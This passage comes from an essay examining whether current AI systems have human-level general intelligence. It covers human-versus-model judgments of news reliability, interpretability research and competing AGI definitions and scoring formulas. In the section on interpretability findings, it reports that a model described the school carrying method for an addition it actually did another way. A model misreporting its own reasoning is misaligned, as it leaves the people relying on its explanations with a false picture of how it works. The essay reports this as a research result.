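The comparison with people was much smaller, covering 31 news sites. Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian-speaking adults, with an average age of 28, and tested them in a laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome. Each participant chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. They then visited six Italian news sites, where they could read up to two articles, rated each site from 1 to 5 on their chosen criteria, and said whether it was reliable. A system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, with separate copies of the model choosing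 the criteria, collecting the articles, rating the site on each criterion and judging its reliability.

| | People | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| Most important criterion | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Whether the site says who owns and funds it | Rarely chosen, often last | Among the top three |
| Manipulative language and professional writing | High priority | Low priority |
| Agreement with NewsGuard | No meaningful agreement | Some, but less than in the English test |

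The people and the system mostly agreed about which sites were unreliable, but the system rejected roughly 80 per cent of the sites that people considered reliable.

These results don't fit the letter's description very well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models often reached the same verdicts as people by different criteria, but the experiment in the preprint found both different criteria and different answers. The models' verdicts resembled the experts', while the people and the Gemini system disagreed about most of the sites that people trusted. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that people often withheld judgment when the evidence was thin. In the preprint's procedure, participants gave a yes or no on each site, which left no room for withholding judgment, although the published version mentions written justifications, where participants might have expressed doubts.

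The study also doesn't show that the human process was better. By NewsGuard's standard, the participants might as well have guessed. They paid attention to tone and style, whereas the system, like a professional fact-checker, wanted to know who owned the site. (The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had a time limit and whom nobody had trained for the job.)

The experiment also didn't directly observe how people and the system made their judgments. Both put factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues suggest that people probably did so because they understood the content and thought about it, and the system because of statistical correlations in its training data. That may be true, but the rankings can't support it, because they are identical on this point. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that models "may rely" on word associations and prior statistics instead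 of reasoning about context.

Quattrociocchi is bolder in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations sound right, but they lose something essential when you learn where they come from. He thinks language models are like this doctor. He writes that they cannot form beliefs or represent truth, so they cannot know when they are making something up.

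Most patients would want to know whether this doctor's diagnoses were correct. If the lack of experience leads to mistakes, as one would expect with a human doctor, a hospital can check for them by comparing the doctor's record with other doctors' records. If the diagnoses stayed as good as any other doctor's for years, even with new and unusual diseases, the remaining objection would be about what the doctor is, which can't be settled by looking at the doctor's record.

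### Is a language model a black box?

In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection to the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues judge both people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. It is reasonable to explain people's behaviour by intelligence, because we don't fully understand how they think and have no other explanation. But we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next token by statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour well enough without appealing to intelligence.

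Unlike *Why machines will still not rule the world*, he doesn't treat AGI as impossible, but he would want evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. In a longer Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci grants that it is often hard to trace how a model produced a particular answer, but he says this makes the model complex, not mysterious.

The argument's weak point is the term "known mechanism". Engineers know the model's architecture and what its training rewards, but this isn't enough to know which procedures the model has learned for adding numbers or writing a poem. Similarly, biologists know that natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but this doesn't explain how somebody checks a proof.

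If a complete mechanical explanation excludes intelligence, as Vannacci's standard implies, no program could ever be intelligent, because every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism. The standard might exclude people too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Block agrees that the process matters but avoids this problem. He expects that engineers who build an intelligent machine will do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he thinks the intelligence would still be the machine's own.

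### What researchers have found inside

Researchers can now partly see which procedures a model has learned. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrived at its answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas, followed by activity that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently identified the state as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

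They also found that the model could plan. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it often chose the rhyme for the second line before starting that line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't think ahead because it outputs one word at a time.

Other results are less favorable to the models. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit from something like a small stored table, then combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. So a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, which is also a reason for caution about the keywords that Loru and colleagues' models gave to justify their verdicts. People often misreport how they reached a decision too, but that doesn't make the models' reports more reliable.

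The model also had internal activity that depended on whether a name was familiar. By default it tended to decline questions about unfamiliar people, and familiar names suppressed that response. Lindsey and colleagues think some hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has little other information about the person. This counts against Quattrociocchi's claim that a model has no way to tell what it knows, though it also shows that the check can easily fail.

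All these findings come from a company studying its own product, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the processing they describe is very different from searching a list of stored conversations. It is hard to say whether that processing is rich enough to meet Block's standard, since he never defined richness.

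A model can also predict well without learning the principle that a person would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. This is close to Quattrociocchi and colleagues' concern that good outputs can come from a poor process. The model was specialised, so the result doesn't apply directly to the large language models of 2026. The researchers also found the problem by testing the model on a new task, on which it did badly.

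Haznitrama and colleagues found in 2026 that the two strongest models had difficulties similar to people's. This is less direct evidence, because although we would expect the similarity if the processes were partly alike, it could have other causes.

### If the failures stopped

None of these findings would decide the matter for Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who holds that behaviour cannot settle what intelligence is. His view has some merit. Shoppers can recognise gold by its colour and weight, but those aren't what makes it gold, and an imitation could have both. Block draws a similar comparison from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, noting that something can look like a typical member of a natural kind, such as a metal or a species, without belonging to it.

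Chemists, though, can say what imitation gold lacks. A critic of language models would have to say which feature of a process makes it intelligent, and why people have it and the models don't. That feature can't be likeness to the human brain unless the critic is willing to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Chen and colleagues' point that we judge one another by behaviour is a good answer to anyone who thinks behaviour is no evidence of intelligence. It doesn't refute Feser, because evidence that intelligence is present doesn't explain what intelligence is.

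Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. don't try to give such an account, so a system that met their standards on new and varied tests would satisfy their definitions even if Feser were right about intelligence.

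## The case that there is no single human level to reach

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept judging intelligence by what a system can achieve, but they doubt that anyone can rank the results on one scale. People tend to place frogs above worms, apes above frogs and humans above apes. They often extend the ranking to machines, with narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence. If this model is wrong, the question of whether AI has reached the human level may have no definite answer.

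### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it once machines meet it, as they did with chess.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a scoring method, Model X, to show why general intelligence is a vague concept. A tester sorts all mental work into types of task, decides how much each type matters, and scores an AI system on every one. A formula then combines the scores, giving a low result for serious incompetence at anything important, however well the system does elsewhere. Model X rates the system's general intelligence at 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

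Critics of using human abilities as the standard for general intelligence think it is unprincipled because it rewards whatever people happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, have a very small working memory, and soon lose skills they don't use. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, and nobody proposes them as the standard.

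Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. No finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, so generality is a matter of degree, and it varies along an enormous number of dimensions. A server running a language model would be useless in a desert without power, and most human plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. There is no natural way to count the dimensions, since finding your way around a city by bus and on foot could be one type of task or two.

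A single scale would still be useful if all these abilities rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several specific intellectual abilities instead of an all-purpose one. This part of their case is weak for people, because psychologists since Spearman have repeatedly found positive correlations between scores on different tests. Several studies have also found a strong general factor across language models. If language models' abilities are correlated, Model X and Model Y will usually rank two language models in the same order.

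Different ways of weighting abilities can rank the models in the same order and still give different results when models are compared with people. Suppose every model is better than people at mathematics and worse at remembering. Whether the models score above people then depends on how much memory counts.

### Phlogiston and horsepower

Some critics go further and deny that general intelligence exists. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. She thinks better scientific ideas can explain anything the concept explained.

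The psychologist Steven Pinker also considers the concept meaningless, though he accepts *g* as a statistical variable. He compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves.

The horsepower comparison helps anyone who wants to keep a human-normed standard. A buyer can check that an engine produces at least 150 horsepower without believing that horsepower is one of its parts. Someone can likewise require certain scores for general intelligence without assuming that one mechanism produces them. Vallor's objection is more of a problem for Chen and colleagues, who infer that the models have general intelligence because it best explains what they can do.

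### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. They regard the Turing test as a test of outward familiarity in speech. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even the octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs, and its architecture is very different, so they consider it the strangest intelligence we have met.

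The first of their two practical conclusions is that a bizarre error doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. A machine that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us if intelligence were a single quantity, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake reveals only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes them as evidence that we aren't generally intelligent.

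Some errors that look senseless also have a pattern. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers only on pictures altered this way and paired with the wrong labels. The new classifiers still did far better than chance on ordinary pictures. The slight changes evidently carried information about what was in a picture, in a form that people can't see.

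This defence covers isolated mistakes. But a system that often failed at everyday tasks could achieve a narrower range of goals, which would count against it under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

A high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but skill at these puzzles may be a sign of wider ability only in people.

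The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Chatbots already surpass people in some ways, so developers would have to make them worse at those things to meet this standard. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a humanlike machine before expecting a superhuman one may be caught off guard. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Burnell and colleagues' profile do not penalize a system for exceeding the human level.

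### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, and that people believe it is because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, is one of the four authors.

Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen as their main example. Many regard him as the greatest chess player ever, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. Evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world, so we are good at walking and seeing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison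 and can't serve as a formal definition.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, because the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

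A small calculation supports the view that there is no single human level. Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. There are therefore 2^1024 possible rules for assigning a yes-or-no verdict to each set of answers, which is more than 10^308. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules.

However, most of those rules have no pattern, and failing to memorise random tables is a poor reason to call a person narrow. A general store stocks many more kinds of thing than a shoe shop, though not everything, and a person differs from a chess program in much the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess programs are narrower than people on "almost any plausible metric".

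Goldfeder and colleagues reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as inconsistent because it uses the word "general" for something that isn't general. They anticipate the reply that this is only a quarrel about a word, and answer that a field has to describe its final goal accurately or researchers will waste effort imitating people. That may be a good reason to aim for something else, but it has no bearing on whether a system matches a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 would still score 57 per cent if Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their standard "human-breadth intelligence".

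Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, and argue that protein folding and laundry should be handled by different AIs.

This standard is much higher than a human-normed one, and it still depends on how tasks are weighted. One system might learn a new board game in an hour and laundry folding in a year, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, a tester would have to decide how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

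### What definitions value

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain why people weight abilities differently. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health or well-being. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so a definition of AGI reflects what its author thinks is worth doing.

OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Definitions that leave out physical skills give mental tasks priority over physical ones. Most definitions also call for testing one system at a time, although firms and academic communities solve problems that no member could solve alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that AI had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the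 models were bad at arithmetic and sticking to facts. The two never explained why those abilities were less important than translation or writing code.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition also involves such a choice, because it counts only success in achieving goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to fill the world with paper clips. It could be brilliant at achieving that goal, but anyone who thinks intelligence includes good judgment about goals would call it rather stupid.

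None of this makes the resulting verdicts arbitrary. Doctors' definition of high blood pressure depends on which risks they think are worth treating, but a reading of 180 over 120 is still high. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider values a flaw in a definition, but they want people to state those values openly and a wider group than AI companies and researchers to have a say in them.

### A clear case or a borderline one?

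Vague words can still have clear cases. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), Schwitzgebel himself notes that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis has borderline cases. His examples include baldness and whether a country is a democracy, yet Norway is clearly a democracy. Chen and colleagues rely on the existence of clear cases when they decline to give an exact threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar argument when discussing superintelligence with Pinker. He couldn't give necessary and sufficient conditions for it, but he was sure that an AI could do things that would convince him.

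One way to tell a clear case from a borderline one is to apply several reasonable, precise definitions of the word. If the result is the same under each, the case is clear.

| What "general intelligence" requires | Pocket calculator | Leading AI systems | Ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence at many unrelated mental tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus memories that outlast a conversation | No | Depends on whether stored notes count | Yes |
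| Full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | No | No, when last scored | Often no |
| Behaviour indistinguishable from a person's on ordinary tasks | No | No | Yes |

A calculator clearly lacks general intelligence. The leading AI systems are clearly not narrow in the way a calculator is, but whether they have general intelligence depends on the requirement. Requiring full marks on the battery is probably too strict for the ordinary sense of the term, since many adults would fail. Requiring lasting memory is harder to dismiss, because nearly every adult has it. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a vague term can have clear cases, but they haven't shown that current systems are a clear case of general intelligence.

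Some of the disagreement comes from the term "AGI". The philosopher P. D. Magnus argues in *Turing cycles* that people needed the term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. "AGI" then came to suggest something beyond ordinary AI, and many people use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues distinguish the two, but Magnus thinks "AGI" still brings to mind C-3PO from *Star Wars* or Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Musser likewise writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has slipped since the time when only technical papers used it.

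Magnus doesn't think "human-level intelligence" is much better. He calls it a "grab bag" of related abilities, so he says AI has it in one sense but not in another.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests a deeper reason for the deadlock, which is that people don't agree on what makes something generally intelligent. By contrast, people who disagree about whether someone is tall still agree that height is what matters. General intelligence is closer to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a complex term of approval that rival groups apply differently, each knowing that the others dispute its use. When Bubeck and colleagues claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, critics largely agreed with them about what the model did, but not about whether it counted as a sign of general intelligence.

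Leaders of AI companies disagree in the same way. Brockman thinks AGI is here, while Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistency among the things still missing. Brockman could agree with Hassabis about those weaknesses and still think current systems qualify.

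### Passing a list without a scale

A system can pass or fail on a stated list of capacities even without a single scale. A learner driver has to pass both an eyesight check and a road test, so no examiner has to decide how much good parking makes up for poor sight. Hendrycks and colleagues set a minimum for each capacity, which works the same way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that the list and the minimums are still arbitrary and centred on people. But a human-normed definition is meant to be centred on people, and they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their view therefore implies that someone who specifies those goals and environments can get a definite answer about that list. Someone with different interests could reasonably choose another list.

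Scoring each capacity also requires weights. Memory includes recalling a story, recognising a face and remembering to buy milk, and a tester who wants one score for memory has to decide how much each counts. The tester could instead require a minimum score on every task, but then a single odd failure would disqualify an otherwise excellent system, and many people would be disqualified too. If a machine's results on different memory tests don't correlate, as Hou and colleagues' findings suggest, it might pass on memory with one reasonable set of tasks and fail with another.

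## Which human sets the bar, and how weaknesses count

A minimum for each capacity has to be based on someone's performance, and definitions of general intelligence choose very different people. Chen and colleagues set one of the lowest bars. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, so a machine only has to compare with someone who clearly has it, even someone without much education. At the other extreme, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which AGI arrives when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. No human meets that bar, including Curie and Einstein.

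Two definitions with similar-sounding standards fall in between. Burnell and colleagues would use the actual results of a sample of adults who finished secondary school, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe someone who has mastered every task on their list.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) compares a machine only with adults who already have the skill in question. For writing English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the 50th percentile much harder to reach than it sounds. A machine at that level in translation, programming and bookkeeping would match a typical translator, programmer and bookkeeper, which hardly anyone could do in all three fields.

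| Reference human | Who uses it | Would most people meet the bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with general intelligence | Chen and colleagues | Yes, by assumption |
| An unskilled person | Morris and colleagues, lowest AI level | Yes |
| The median adult with secondary schooling | Burnell and colleagues, middle profile | Not in all ten faculties at once |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | No, since the bar is full marks |
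| The median person among those with each skill | Morris and colleagues, second AI level | No, since most people lack many of the skills |
| An expert in each field | Morris and colleagues, third AI level | No |
| A composite of the best experts | The definition with "the smartest humans" | No, nobody would |

A bar that most people could not meet is too high for a definition of general intelligence, but it may still mark an important stage in technology.

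### Performance and breadth as separate axes

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, designed the grid that has calculator software in its narrow column. The rows show levels of performance and the columns show breadth. The examples date from 2023, and their placement was approximate even then.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator | People doing small jobs online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
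| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

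Deep Blue is three rows above ChatGPT but in the narrow column, so which of them is more advanced depends on the axis.

One system can also belong in different rows for different tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems from about 2024 were still Emerging overall by this scheme. These ratings are now out of date, since GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery by 2025.

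The grid still helps show who disagrees with whom. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging row to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, and the Virtuoso row, three levels higher, to OpenAI's economic definition.

The breadth axis is much less exact. To reach a level, a machine must perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, because individual people have uneven abilities too, yet are still generally intelligent. They did not settle the share, or whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid allows only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

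### Above the median in everything

Scoring above the median is a demanding requirement when it applies to ten faculties at once. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, each faculty would halve the share of people who qualify, leaving (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1 per cent), above the median in all ten.

People's abilities are in fact positively correlated, which makes all-round success more common. Suppose that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 and that the scores follow a bell curve. One way to build such scores is this:

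1. For each person, draw eleven independent random numbers, Z₀ to Z₁₀, from the same bell curve centred on zero.
2. Let the person's score in faculty *i* be Xᵢ = Zᵢ − Z₀. Half the variance of each score comes from Z₀, which all ten scores share, so any two scores correlate at 0.5.
3. The median score is 0, so the person is above the median in faculty *i* when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀.
4. The person is above the median in all ten when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

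Both results are illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured all ten faculties in one large sample of people. A correlation of 0.5 is at least realistic, because the largest component of ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 explains 55 per cent of the variance, and Krakauer reports a range of 40 to 60 per cent for people.

Working the same model numerically for other minimums gives these results:

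| Minimum required in each of ten faculties | Share of people who would meet it |
|---|---|
| 99th percentile | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Median | 1 in 11 |
| 14th percentile | Half |
| 2nd percentile | 88 per cent |

A bar of "above the median in everything" doesn't describe an average person, because ten out of eleven people in the sample used to set it would fail. A minimum that nearly all adults can meet in every faculty has to be set at about the 2nd percentile. That would still be a real test for a machine, because a system that retained nothing from one day to the next would presumably fall below it.

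A longer list of tests also excludes more people. With *n* tests in place of ten, the share of people above the median in all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), so with fifty tests it would be only 1 person in 51. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a particularly strict rule of this kind. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system has to reach a threshold in every family. If the thresholds are fixed percentiles, each new set of tests disqualifies more people.

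Many more people meet the bar if it allows a few weaknesses. In the model, Z₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven numbers, so a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of faculties from zero to ten. Two people in eleven would therefore be above it in at least nine, and five in eleven in at least six. A rule of "most faculties", like Morris and colleagues' rule of "most tasks", is much closer to what an ordinary person can do.

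A machine only just above the median in all ten faculties would match just 1 in 11 people in everything. These are the people below the median in all ten, who by symmetry are as common as those above it in all ten. Everyone else would beat the machine in at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a machine above the median in all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but for a machine only just above the median, that is true only of each faculty taken separately. A machine at the 99th percentile throughout would match about 93 per cent of people in everything, which fits their description of it as able to match almost anyone.

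### One set of scores, several totals

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used their own battery to estimate GPT-5's component scores as 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. The average is 57 per cent, and the minimum is 0, for long-term memory storage.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is also 0 because the score for memory storage is 0. The geometric mean of the other nine scores is 58 per cent.

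Without speed, hearing and memory storage, GPT-5 scores 48 out of 70, or 69 per cent, which is still not near full marks. There are reasons for leaving out each of them, but GPT-5 also happens to average only 3 out of 10 across the three. Leaving out its three best components instead (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) would give it 28 out of 70, or 40 per cent. It is therefore important to settle the list of components before seeing the scores.

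### The coherence-based measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that an average hides failures. A machine with excellent reasoning and no memory can get a respectable total, although it could hardly manage a job that needs both. Fourati thinks a better measure would reward balance, and builds one from the generalised mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / *n*)^(1/p)

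Here s₁ to s_n are the component scores, and *p* controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The invented machine that scored 90 for reasoning and 40 for memory has a generalised mean of 65 when *p* is 1, 60 when *p* is 0 and about 55 when *p* is −1. The median adult in that example scored 60 on both tests, so the adult's mean is 60 whatever *p* is. The machine therefore beats the adult when *p* is 1, ties when *p* is 0 and loses when *p* is −1.

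Fourati doesn't choose one value of *p* but averages the results over all values from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

GPT-5 scores about 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 about 7. Fourati used the version of the battery results that gives GPT-5 an average of 58. The choice of *p*, like the weights, affects how far a system appears to be from meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but not whether it meets it.

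The objection to averaging is fair, but the figure of 24 per cent depends heavily on how the formula treats a zero. The harmonic mean divides by each score, and dividing by zero is impossible, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This is also why the paper gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16 per cent rather than 0. The published results correspond to a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, the coherence score would be about 36 per cent. Nobody has measured whether GPT-5's memory storage is closer to a millionth or a hundredth of a person's, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

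Fourati also considers an imaginary successor identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 3 out of 10 for memory storage. Its average would rise only from 58 to 61 per cent, but the formula would raise its coherence score from 24 to about 55. GPT-5's low coherence score is therefore mostly due to its zero for memory storage. Fourati sees the large jump as a merit, because the weakest ability is the bottleneck. That may be right for an engineer deciding what to fix next, but a measure that jumps 31 points after so small an improvement is a poor guide to how general a system is.

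As outside support, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which one version scored about 18 per cent and another about 10. GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent it scored on a different benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its makers made the questions, and there is no particular reason to expect results on a reasoning test to match a score lowered by a lack of memory.

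### People who lack an ability

The strongest reason to doubt a strict minimum is that some people would fail it. Imagine three well-educated adults who would get full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery except where a condition prevents it:

- A woman with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories of new events. She loses up to 10 points for memory storage, which leaves 90.
- A blind man loses 10 points for visual processing and 4 for visual working memory, which leaves at most 86.
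- A man with severe dyscalculia, a lifelong difficulty with numbers, might lose all 10 points for mathematics and 1 for quick arithmetic, which leaves 89.

Few people would deny that all three have general intelligence. But if the condition reduces a component to 0, the minimum and the geometric mean are both 0, as they are for GPT-5. With Fourati's floor, the woman with amnesia would have a coherence score of about 38 per cent, closer to GPT-5's score than to 100, even though she has full marks in nine of the ten components.

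Fourati cites psychological research that associates extreme imbalance between abilities with functional impairment. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that a machine with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". Both points are about how well a person or machine can function, and impaired functioning is different from a lack of general intelligence. The woman may be unable to live alone or hold a job and still be able to follow a complicated argument and find the mistake in it.

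These cases are evidence against defining general intelligence as a minimum level in every capacity. Such a minimum could still define what it takes to match a well-educated adult, because someone with severe amnesia plainly doesn't match other adults at remembering. Burnell and colleagues claim that a machine behind people in one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is reasonable if it means the full range of human abilities, but it would be much harder to defend if it meant that the machine had no general intelligence.

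The cases don't support averaging either. Suppose the blind man is a brilliant lawyer. We would be just as willing to say he has general intelligence if he were a mediocre lawyer, so we aren't counting his legal skill as compensation for his lack of vision. He seems to qualify because he has enough other abilities.

He can also often reach the same goal by another route, such as reading braille or finding his way around a room by touch and sound. This differs from letting a high score in one subject cancel a low score in another, since being good at calculus doesn't help anyone remember a visitor's name. Burnell and colleagues allow for this kind of compensation in perception, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. On their list the blind man has a weakness within one faculty, whereas on Hendrycks and colleagues' list vision is a separate component.

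### Are human deficits more isolated?

The natural reply is that a person with one of these conditions has lost one ability and kept nearly all the others, while a machine's weaknesses may be spread much more widely. GPT-5 scored less than half marks in five of the ten components. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe the leading models as expert at many hard tasks while failing at others that are simple for most people. Such failures might resemble a human impairment if they were confined to one narrow area, but the comparison would be much weaker if they occurred in many.

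Human amnesia usually leaves a good deal of memory intact. A 1980 study by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, which Burnell and colleagues cite, found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill, although they couldn't remember new facts. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of memory storage, including the part that tests whether a system retains a procedure, so calling its condition "amnesia" probably understates it.

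Another version of the reply is that people with amnesia acquired their knowledge and reasoning while their memory still worked, so their intelligence depended on memory even if it no longer does. This is plausible for someone who develops amnesia as an adult, but it doesn't explain the other cases, because many blind people were born blind and dyscalculia is usually lifelong. The definitions here also concern what a person or machine can do now, not how they became intelligent.

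Having several deficits does not automatically rule out general intelligence either. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, yet she graduated from college and wrote books. She would have lost at least a quarter of the points on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. Her case is a good argument against simply counting failed components. But both her losses were sensory, and she could learn through touch. GPT-5's weaknesses also included working memory and the reliable recall of facts, which are harder to replace with another source of information.

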